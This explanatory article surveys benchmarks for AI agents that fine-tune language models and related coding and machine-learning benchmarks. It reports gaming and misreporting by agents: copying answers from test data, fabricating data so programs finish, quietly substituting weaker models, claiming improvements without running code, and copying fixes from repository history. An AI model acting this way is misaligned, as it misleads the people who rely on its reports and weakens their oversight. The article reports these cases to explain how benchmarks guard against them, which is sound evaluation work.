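# Benchmarks for AI Agents That Fine-Tune Language Models, and What Coding and Machine-Learning Benchmarks Leave Out

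## What does fine-tuning a language model involve, and what would an agent have to do?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further. A developer uses a chosen body of data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model gets better at a task, such as following instructions or writing Python. People used to do this work, with much trial and error. Since March 2026, several research groups have published benchmarks that give it to an AI agent. The agent receives a small model and a goal, and has to return a better model.

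### Base models and instruct models

A language model starts with pretraining. The model goes through an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. An instruct model, which a developer has trained to follow instructions, replies that the capital is Paris.

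Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it can make a large difference. The Allen Institute for AI released two versions of OLMoE, a small instruct model, that differed almost only in their post-training. According to Lambert, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between them. He explains such gains by saying that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has. He thinks this explanation holds for light training recipes but probably fails for the heavy ones that leading laboratories now use. An agent with a few hours on one GPU would be limited to light recipes.

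### The methods

Most projects begin with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same formula, but in SFT the sum usually leaves out the prompt, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than to predict what users will ask. SFT also uses a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights.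 Lambert puts the usual rate at ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

Changing every weight takes a great deal of GPU memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs much less because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains a 4,000 by 16 matrix $B$ and a 16 by 4,000 matrix $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. This means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, so that the model has its original shape again.

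SFT needs good answers to copy, but for many requests, such as a poem or advice, it is easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. Preference training uses such comparisons. In its classic form, the developer first trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The estimated probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

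Some answers a program can check. A sum is right or wrong, and a Python function passes its tests or fails them, so the reward can come from the check itself. GRPO is a common way to train on such rewards. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and estimates how good each answer is relative to the rest of the group. In the usual version the advantage of answer $i$ is

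$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore does little for a model that never succeeds, which is one reason for doing SFT first.

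In distillation, the training signal comes from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer trains a weaker model, the student, to match the teacher's outputs. In the simplest case, the teacher writes the answers and the developer uses them for ordinary SFT. Google trained its Gemma 3 models with distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and one of these models is the student in the run described below.

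### Templates, end tokens and checkpoints

A good deal of post-training is about layout. An instruct model works on conversations laid out in a fixed pattern called the chat template. Special tokens mark the beginning and end of the user's turn and the beginning of the model's turn. Another token marks the end of the answer, and the software that runs the model stops when that token appears. The details differ even within one family of models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the base models end their output with an end-of-sequence token and the instruct models with an end-of-turn token. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) notes that the base version of Gemma-3-4B has no chat template, so the developer has to supply one.

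Formatting mistakes can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. If the training examples lack the end token, the model may give the right answer and then keep generating text. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) put every question to its four base models in a chat template, with no worked examples on most tests. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the base models averaged 8.5%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. In an exercise Lambert suggests, a small base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers, but after a few hundred steps of SFT it gives short answers and stops.

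During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint may not be the best. Teams often train with several learning rates and keep the checkpoint that does best on a test set of questions held out of the training data.

### Agents and the two kinds of benchmark

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by writing code, running commands and reading the results. The model itself can only produce text, so it relies on surrounding software called a scaffold. Rank and colleagues describe a loop in which the scaffold gives the model the current context, extracts and runs any command in the reply, adds the result to the context and repeats. The scaffold also manages permissions and shortens the context when it grows too long for the model. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. The choice of scaffold matters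 enough that the Open Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, scores the model and scaffold together.

Research on agents that fine-tune models uses two kinds of benchmark, and confusing them leads to misread results. An agent benchmark, such as PostTrainBench, tests the agent, while a target benchmark tests the model that the agent has trained. HumanEval is a target benchmark that measures how many short Python functions the trained model can complete correctly from a description. If the trained model solves 40% of HumanEval, that 40% is the model's score, and how to convert it into a score for the agent is a separate decision. HumanEval can cause further confusion because the agent writes code to train a model to write code, and HumanEval tests only the trained model's code.

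### The steps of a project

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) sums up the agent's job as data discovery, recipe selection, training and iteration. In more detail, a fine-tuning project runs roughly like this:

1. Read the goal: which model, which target benchmark, how much time, and what the rules forbid.
2. Find or make data. Lambert's advice is to look for prompts that resemble the tasks on which the model has to improve. The answers can come from a public dataset, from a teacher model, or from the agent itself.
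3. Clean the data and put it into the right format. For Gemma 4, Google filtered out duplicates, personal information, unsafe outputs and examples in which the model misidentified itself. Format can depend on the model: in the experiments of *Weak-Driven Learning*, the Gemma base model did not reliably follow the tags that marked off reasoning from answer, and the researchers stripped the tags for that model only.
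4. Choose a method and its settings, including the learning rate, the number of examples per step (the batch size) and the number of passes through the data (epochs).
5. Train.
6. Evaluate the checkpoint on the target benchmark or on something close to it.
7. Study the failures. A model that cannot solve a problem needs different data from a model that solves it and prints the solution in the wrong place.
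8. Go back to whichever step caused the trouble, as often as time allows.
9. Hand in a checkpoint that loads and runs on the examiner's software.

### One run, from 0% to 37.3%

Rank and colleagues print a condensed trace of one such project. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, running in the Claude Code scaffold. Its task was to train the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, for the HumanEval benchmark. The agent had internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, and the rules barred it from training on the test questions.

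The agent began by writing a list of seven tasks, checking the timer and checking that the GPU was available. It then evaluated the unmodified base model on 20 problems, and the model scored 0%. A model that can solve one problem in ten would still score zero on a test this small about one time in eight, but a separate measurement also found a very low score. Rank and colleagues tested this base model with worked examples in the prompt and without the chat template, and it scored 0.5% on HumanEval.

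The agent searched the web for Magicoder OSS-Instruct, a public set of coding exercises, to use as training data. It wrote a script for SFT with LoRA that included a filter against contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. The filter listed more than 70 function names from HumanEval and removed any example that defined a function with one of those names.

The first training run used 203,178 examples for two epochs. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, it had completed 38% of its steps and the progress bar showed nine hours left, so the full run would have taken about 14 hours and 43 minutes. The project had a limit of ten hours, and the command timed out. Measuring the speed over a few minutes of training would have shown that the run would take too long. The mistake used up more than half of the time the agent spent on the project.

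With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut training to one epoch on 20,000 examples and raised the batch size from 4 to 8. This run finished, but the evaluation crashed because the trained model's folder lacked a file named preprocessor_config.json. Gemma-3-4B can take images as well as text, and the evaluation software required the file that specifies how to prepare images, although HumanEval contains none. The agent worked out the cause from the error message and copied the file from Google's published base model. Gemma then solved 43 of 150 problems, or 28.7%. *Weak-Driven Learning* reports a related problem with the same model, in which training saved a text-only checkpoint but vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, loaded Gemma 3 only in its image-and-text form.

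One more round of training, with 30,000 examples and two epochs, raised the score to 37.3%, or 56 of 150 problems, and the agent submitted that checkpoint. Luck could explain part of the gain of 13 problems in this round, but not the overall rise from almost nothing. The project took 104 turns of the loop and 9 hours and 20 minutes. Calls to Claude cost $4.62, and the GPU cost $23 to $28 at the rate of $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume.

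Some of what the agent did was ordinary software work: writing a script that runs, reading an error message, finding the missing file, copying the result into the right folder. The file repair made the difference between no score and 28.7% without changing any weights, and a programmer who had never trained a model could have done it. Choosing the dataset and defining what counts as a copy of a test question were decisions about data, though the agent carried both out in code. Choosing SFT and LoRA and setting the number of epochs and the batch size were decisions about training. The timeout is harder to classify. It produced an exit code, as a software fault would, but the program had no bug. The agent had misjudged how much data one GPU can process in the time allowed, and the remedy was to train on less.

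The printed trace of this run doesn't show step 7, the study of failures, in which the agent would read Gemma's wrong answers and change the data because of them. Between the scores of 28.7% and 37.3%, it shows only more examples and a second epoch. The trace is condensed, so it may have left such a step out. It is also unclear what Gemma learned. Rank and colleagues expect the first gains on their benchmark to come fairly easily, from teaching base models to follow instructions and put their answers in the right format. Some of the 37.3% probably comes from gains of this kind, and the score alone can't separate them from any real improvement in programming.

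## What do SWE-bench and ScienceAgentBench measure?

Restoring Gemma's missing file was a software repair, and SWE-bench tests only this kind of work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, and scores on a subset of it became standard in announcements of new models. ScienceAgentBench tests the kind of data analysis that scientists do for their papers. Both benchmarks score an agent by running its code, which usually takes minutes. Critics say that neither covers training language models.

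### From an issue to a patch

SWE-bench gives an agent the text of a GitHub issue, in which a user reports a bug or requests a feature, and the project's code repository as it stood before a developer addressed the issue. The developer did so in a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and often to the project's tests. The agent submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and which to remove.

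One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python code. Its napoleon_use_param setting switches between two ways of laying out a function's parameters. According to the issue, a section headed "Other Parameters" is formatted incorrectly when the setting is on. The developer's fix makes the responsible function check the setting and, if it is on, format the section like any other list of parameters. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch always formatted the section as if the setting were on. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The patch failed that test, so the task counted as unsolved, although the patch had probably fixed the formatting problem reported in the issue.

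SWE-bench uses two sets of tests to judge a patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is applied, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent sees none of these tests, and its patch gets no credit if it fails even one.

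To check a patch, a program resets the repository, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. This typically takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no GPU. Setting up the software environments takes longer, but a laboratory has to do it only once. UK AISI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to running the benchmark with the British AI Security Institute's software, estimates that setup for 500 tasks takes up to several hours and about 280 GB of storage.

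A success on SWE-bench shows that the patch produces the tested behaviour. It doesn't show that the rest of the project still works, because the pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original developer edited. It also doesn't show that a maintainer would accept the patch. Jimenez and colleagues warn that code from language models is often less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's, and the tests don't measure these qualities except by accident.

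### Where the tasks come from

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that a project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and discarded the pull request if installation failed or the fix made no failing test pass. Of the 2,294 tasks that remained, 850 come from Django, a framework for building websites. Another 229 come from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but the agent repairs the library's code in those tasks too, and nobody scores a trained model.

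The average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines of code, while the median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change.

Many of the original tasks were unfair because their tests rejected correct fixes or their issues were too vague to act on. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals, with three engineers on each. The engineers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A SWE-bench score quoted without further detail is usually a score on Verified.

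The SWE-bench paper includes a fine-tuning project. To make SWE-Llama, Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other repositories, dropped the longest ones, trained two models with LoRA and kept the checkpoints that did best on 100 held-out examples. Training the smaller model took 20 hours on four GPUs. SWE-bench does not require agents to do any of these steps, which are the ones listed above for a fine-tuning project.

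### From 2% to 97%

The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set. A search program picked files from the repository, and Claude 2 wrote a patch in one reply without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the developer had edited, it solved only 4.8%.

Later models worked inside scaffolds that let them search the repository, run code and try again. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. On 1 September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because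 scores have so little room left to rise.

The models account for most, but not all, of this rise. The 1.96% was scored on the full set, which includes the unfair tasks that the engineers later removed. Scaffolds also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute's page for its own runs, reports that the same models scored significantly higher after a major upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

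### Faulty tests and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had previously promoted. It had audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is to add support for type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, the name the original developer chose, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of task, but neither their filter nor the three reviewers for Verified removed this one. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out.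 For example, a pull request to the algebra library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, but the task description gave only one of them.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The 16.4% is a minimum because the auditors didn't examine the remaining tasks, where most of the tests that are too weak to reject bad patches would be.

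The second problem was contamination. The repositories, issues and fixes are all public, and models are trained on public code. To test for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task. Each of the three reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced a fix to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed parts of them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

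Together, memory and faulty tests can make a high score a poor measure of programming skill. OpenAI considered the 82 faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on 500 tasks, which means it failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes, or guessed the unstated requirements from each project's conventions. The auditors may also have judged some tasks too harshly. We can't tell from the score which of these explanations is right, and an equally skilled model that had never seen the repositories might score ten points lower.

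By September 2026 Epoch AI had labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Score differences among the leading models are no longer meaningful, but the earlier progress was real. A model that solves 75% of the tasks can repair software in a way that Claude 2 could not, whether or not the last 82 tasks are sound.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks are longer than those in Verified, but each is still built from a change in a project's history and checked with tests.

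Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the repositories assessed the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

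As in Verified, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out what the tests required. Some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The agents flagged this last fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Broken tasks can thus raise a score as well as lower it, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for them. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could not have scored that high.

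OpenAI has an interest in how Pro is judged. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, suspects a connection between the audit and the company's launch of GPT-5.6 the next day. The largest version of that model scored 64.6% on Pro, against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro before the audit, because some models copied the solutions from the repositories' own history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its runs of Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting off the network.

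### ScienceAgentBench: one program per task

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 102 tasks based on 44 peer-reviewed publications in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The agent receives a short instruction, a description of the data and, in some experiments, a few notes from an expert. It submits one Python program that does the whole task.

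In one of the chemistry tasks, the program has to use a supplied dataset of drugs to train a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether the US regulator has approved it, then save the model's predictions for a set of test drugs. The task counts as solved if the predictions have a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues set the threshold by running their own reference program five times and choosing a level it reached every time. Other tasks involve mapping gaps in Toronto's fire service or finding when a person wearing a motion sensor fell asleep.

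Nine graduate students built ScienceAgentBench's tasks. They looked for papers with openly licensed code and data, adapted the code into a reference program, and wrote the instruction and a script to check the result. They began with 110 tasks and dropped four whose programs ran too long or were hard to install. Nine experts from the four fields then judged whether the tasks resembled real work in their disciplines. On their advice, the team reworded 41 instructions and removed three tasks. Finally, the students ran one another's programs and discarded one task because they could not replicate its result.

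In early trials, some agents skipped the modelling and copied the correct answers from the test data. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced those answers with dummy values in the tasks that involve building a model. They also removed five random data points from most test sets, so if an agent reproduces a memorised program that downloads the public version of the data, its results won't match the expected ones.

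### Four measurements and what they add

The first measurement is whether the program runs without errors and saves its output under the right name. The second is the success rate, the share of tasks on which the output meets the task's own criterion. For figures, GPT-4o, a language model, compares the agent's picture with the reference picture and scores it. In the Toronto task, the average of three scores has to reach 60. Another measurement is the average price of the model calls per task.

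The third, CodeBERTScore, measures how closely the program resembles the reference. A language model turns every token of both programs into a vector. Precision $P$ is the average similarity between each token of the agent's program and its best match in the reference, recall $R$ is the same in the other direction, and the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chen and colleagues set the similarity score to 100 for any program that solves its task, since a good solution may look different from theirs. This makes the published averages misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed to run and revise its program but given no expert notes, solved 32.4% of the tasks and averaged 86.4 on similarity. Llama 3.1 70B, writing its program in one go, solved 5.9% and averaged 81.5. For both agents, the failed programs must have averaged about 80. They were about equally similar to the reference solutions, so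 most of the difference in the averages comes from the success rate.

The table gives results for runs without the expert notes. Direct prompting means the model writes the program once, without running it. Self-debug lets the model run the program, read the errors and revise. OpenHands is a fuller scaffold with a command line and a web browser. Chen and colleagues ran each task three times and reported the best run, so the table also shows the average over single runs.

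| Model and method | Program runs (best of three) | Success (best of three) | Success (average run) | Cost per task (best of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 51.0% | 17.7% | 11.8% | $0.017 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 87.3% | 21.6% | 14.1% | $0.958 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-debug | 92.2% | 32.4% | 22.9% | $0.057 |
| o1-preview, self-debug | 92.2% | 42.2% | 27.1% | $0.636 |

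These models date from 2024, and their scores don't show what agents can do on the same tasks now. The wide gap between how many programs ran and how many succeeded is still informative. Chen and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by Claude with self-debug and found that 30 of them mainly needed better reasoning and self-checking. When Claude could not load the real data, it sometimes made up data so that the program would finish. When it could not build the type of neural network a task called for, it sometimes substituted a simpler one that performed worse. Neither kind of program crashes, so the agent gets no error message to help it fix the problem.

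Success on ScienceAgentBench shows that an agent can reproduce a known result from a clear instruction and prepared data. Chen and colleagues test only the writing of code, and leave out reading the literature, proposing ideas and planning experiments. Some of the tasks involve training a model, and these are graded on the model's predictions. But Chen and colleagues accepted only tasks whose reference program finishes within ten minutes, and they acknowledge that this left them with fewer tasks that involve large datasets or complex methods. Ten minutes is enough to train a small network on a table of drugs, but the agent that fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B needed hours.

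## What do MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench measure?

Agents on ScienceAgentBench reproduce an analysis that someone has already done. On MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, the agent instead gets an open-ended machine-learning problem and tries to reach the best score it can. To do well, it has to run experiments and learn from the results, as in fine-tuning. But the models it trains are mostly predictors for images, tables or short texts. For this reason, *TREX* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) classes such benchmarks as tests of isolated sub-tasks or traditional machine learning.

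### MLAgentBench: beat the starter code by 10%

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) contains 13 tasks, each with a description, starter files and a program that scores the final submission. In one task, the starter files include a script that trains a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the agent has to raise the network's accuracy. In others, the agent has to predict house prices, sort research papers by subject or find aircraft contrails in images. In two, it has to make code run faster.

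The agent can read, write and copy files and run any Python script. It may therefore change anything in the training code, including the type of network, the learning rate and the number of epochs, unless the description sets a limit. In a typical task, the agent saves its predictions for the test examples in a file, and the evaluator compares them with the test answers, which are not in the folder. Most agents had 50 actions and five hours per run.

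A run succeeds if the final score is at least 10% better than that of the starter code, so an accuracy of 50% would have to reach 55%. This rule works badly on some tasks. On CLRS, which involves imitating classic algorithms, Huang and colleagues list a success rate of 42.9% for the baseline itself, presumably because results vary between training runs. The house-price task has no starter model to beat, and all seven language models got an average improvement of exactly 100% on it, so any valid file of predictions seems to have counted as a success. One table caption still contains a question, apparently left in by accident, about how to compute an improvement when a task has no baseline.

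The best agent used Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, and succeeded in 37.5% of its runs. It succeeded in every run on house prices and in five of eight runs on CIFAR-10, but failed every run on six tasks. One of these was BabyLM, which involves training a language model on ten million words, and no other agent succeeded on it either. Some agents claimed an improvement without running the script they had edited. With most models, results tended to get worse the longer the agent worked.

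These results are now mainly of historical interest, though *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) still uses the benchmark to evaluate newly trained agents. *FML-bench* (2025) objects that most of the tasks are single-file scripts, which real projects rarely are. *MLRC-Bench* tests the MLAgentBench scaffold on seven research competitions, which are harder. The best agent there combined the scaffold with an experimental Gemini model and closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human score. This measure is much stricter than MLAgentBench's 10% improvement on starter code, so the drop from 37.5% to 9.3% doesn't mean that agents got worse.

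### MLE-bench: medals against human competitors

Kaggle is a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete for the best score. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* by turning 75 finished Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. They began with 5,673 competitions, dropped those in Kaggle's less carefully vetted community section, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to present-day engineering. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 tasks in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the other 15 would take longer.

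The agent receives the competition's description and data but no starter code. It submits a CSV file (a plain-text table) of predictions for the test examples, not the model that made them. Under the rules, the predictions must come from a separate model rather than the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may not look up other people's solutions. The agent can use a local server to check whether its file is valid, but it can't see its score.

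Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The training data for a competition on New York taxi fares had 55 million examples, so they set aside only 9,914, the size of the original test set. To check that the old and new test sets were about equally difficult, they compared the scores of Kaggle's sample submission on both.

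This makes it possible to place the agent's score on the competition's original leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard, since teams sometimes tuned their submissions too closely to the public one. The rank needed for a medal depends on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
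| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. The agent has 24 hours and one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory for each attempt, so one pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU hours.

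### One competition, from data to medal

In a 2019 competition, a group of British universities asked for predictions of the scalar coupling constant, which describes the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists need these constants to work out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. Quantum mechanical calculations give accurate values but take days or weeks per molecule, and a trained model could be much faster.

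The original training data has 4.66 million pairs of atoms. A table lists the molecule, the two atoms, the coupling type and the coupling constant for each pair. Other files give the position of every atom. If Chan and colleagues followed their usual 10% rule, the new test set has about 466,000 pairs. According to the description, no molecule appears in both the training and the test data.

An agent could start by computing the distance between the two atoms and listing the elements around them, then train a model to predict the constant from these features. Files with electric charges, dipole moments and other useful properties cover only the training molecules, so a model that takes these properties as inputs will do well in training but lack them on the test set.

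The agent also needs its own way of comparing models, because the server doesn't give scores. It can hold back some of the training data, but it should hold back whole molecules rather than random pairs of atoms. Otherwise the model will have trained on other pairs from the same molecules, and its score will be misleadingly high.

After training, the agent predicts a constant for every test pair and saves the file. The grading program then computes

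$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of coupling types, $n_t$ the number of pairs of type $t$, $y_i$ the true constant and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. Lower scores are better. If the predictions are off by 1 on average for every type, the score is 0, and if they are off by 0.1, it is about −2.3. Because of the logarithm, cutting a type's error by 1% lowers the score by the same amount however large that type's constants are.

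Suppose 2,000 teams had entered and the agent's score would have placed it 150th. Bronze goes to the top 200, silver to the top 100 and gold to the top 14, so the agent gets bronze. The headline percentage counts any medal as one success, so this bronze counts as much as a gold would, but 201st place would have counted as a failure.

### From 16.9% to six medals out of seven

The best agent in the original MLE-bench tests won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until the time is nearly up, whereas agents using the other two scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes.

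More attempts helped too. From $n$ runs of a competition, of which $c$ won a medal, Chan and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one medal in $k$ attempts as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average it over the competitions. If an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs, the estimate is 12.5% for one attempt and 77% for eight. For o1-preview, the average rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. A score from the best of several attempts therefore can't be set beside a score from single ones.

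The medals GPT-4o could win on MLE-bench evidently didn't depend on heavy training. It won medals in 8.7% of attempts with the usual single GPU, 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, it never tried to use the second GPU, though a better agent might make more use of the hardware. Fine-tuning even a small language model, by contrast, is hardly practical without a GPU.

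A few of the competitions involve language models. No agent won a medal in the category for fine-tuning large language models, but o1-preview won medals in a third of its attempts in a separate category for training language models. Chan and colleagues note that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric, which AI researchers often have to work out themselves. They call for more evaluations that are closer to the daily work of people who train large language models.

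Agents have improved a great deal since 2024. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent attempted all 75 competitions and took the top place on the leaderboard in 33. In *EurekAgent* (2026), an agent won medals in six of seven competitions (85.7%), with one attempt at each. All seven came from the 22 that Chan and colleagues rated as the least complex. o1-preview had won medals in 34.3% of its attempts on those 22, which is a fairer baseline than its 17% across all 75. One more failure would have lowered the new score to 71%. The agent was also not tested on the 53 more complex competitions, where o1-preview won medals in about a tenth of its attempts.

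Some of the progress may have little to do with machine learning, because an agent that always submits a valid file will win more medals even if its models are no better. *FML-bench* criticises MLE-bench for its emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats. In 2024, 45% of GPT-4o's attempts with AIDE ended without a valid submission. *The FM Agent* describes its own rate of valid submissions as near-perfect.

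Comparing agents with old leaderboards has other weaknesses. Agents today have software and methods that a team in 2019 did not, and they may have read the winners' explanations during training. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for the second problem by rewriting all the descriptions so that the competitions were hard to recognise. Its medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't relying on memory, but it doesn't cover later models.

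### RE-Bench and PaperBench: the effect of time

RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, which human experts worked on as well as agents. One problem is to fine-tune a small language model, which makes RE-Bench the closest forerunner of the benchmarks that have appeared since March 2026. According to *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), most of the problems come with a scoring function that measures exactly how well the agent is doing. The agent can try one variant after another and keep whichever scores best. MLE-bench doesn't provide such a function, so in the coupling competition the agent had to build its own test.

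On RE-Bench, agents did better than the experts with short time budgets but worse with longer ones. Any claim about whether agents beat people on these tasks therefore has to include the time budget.

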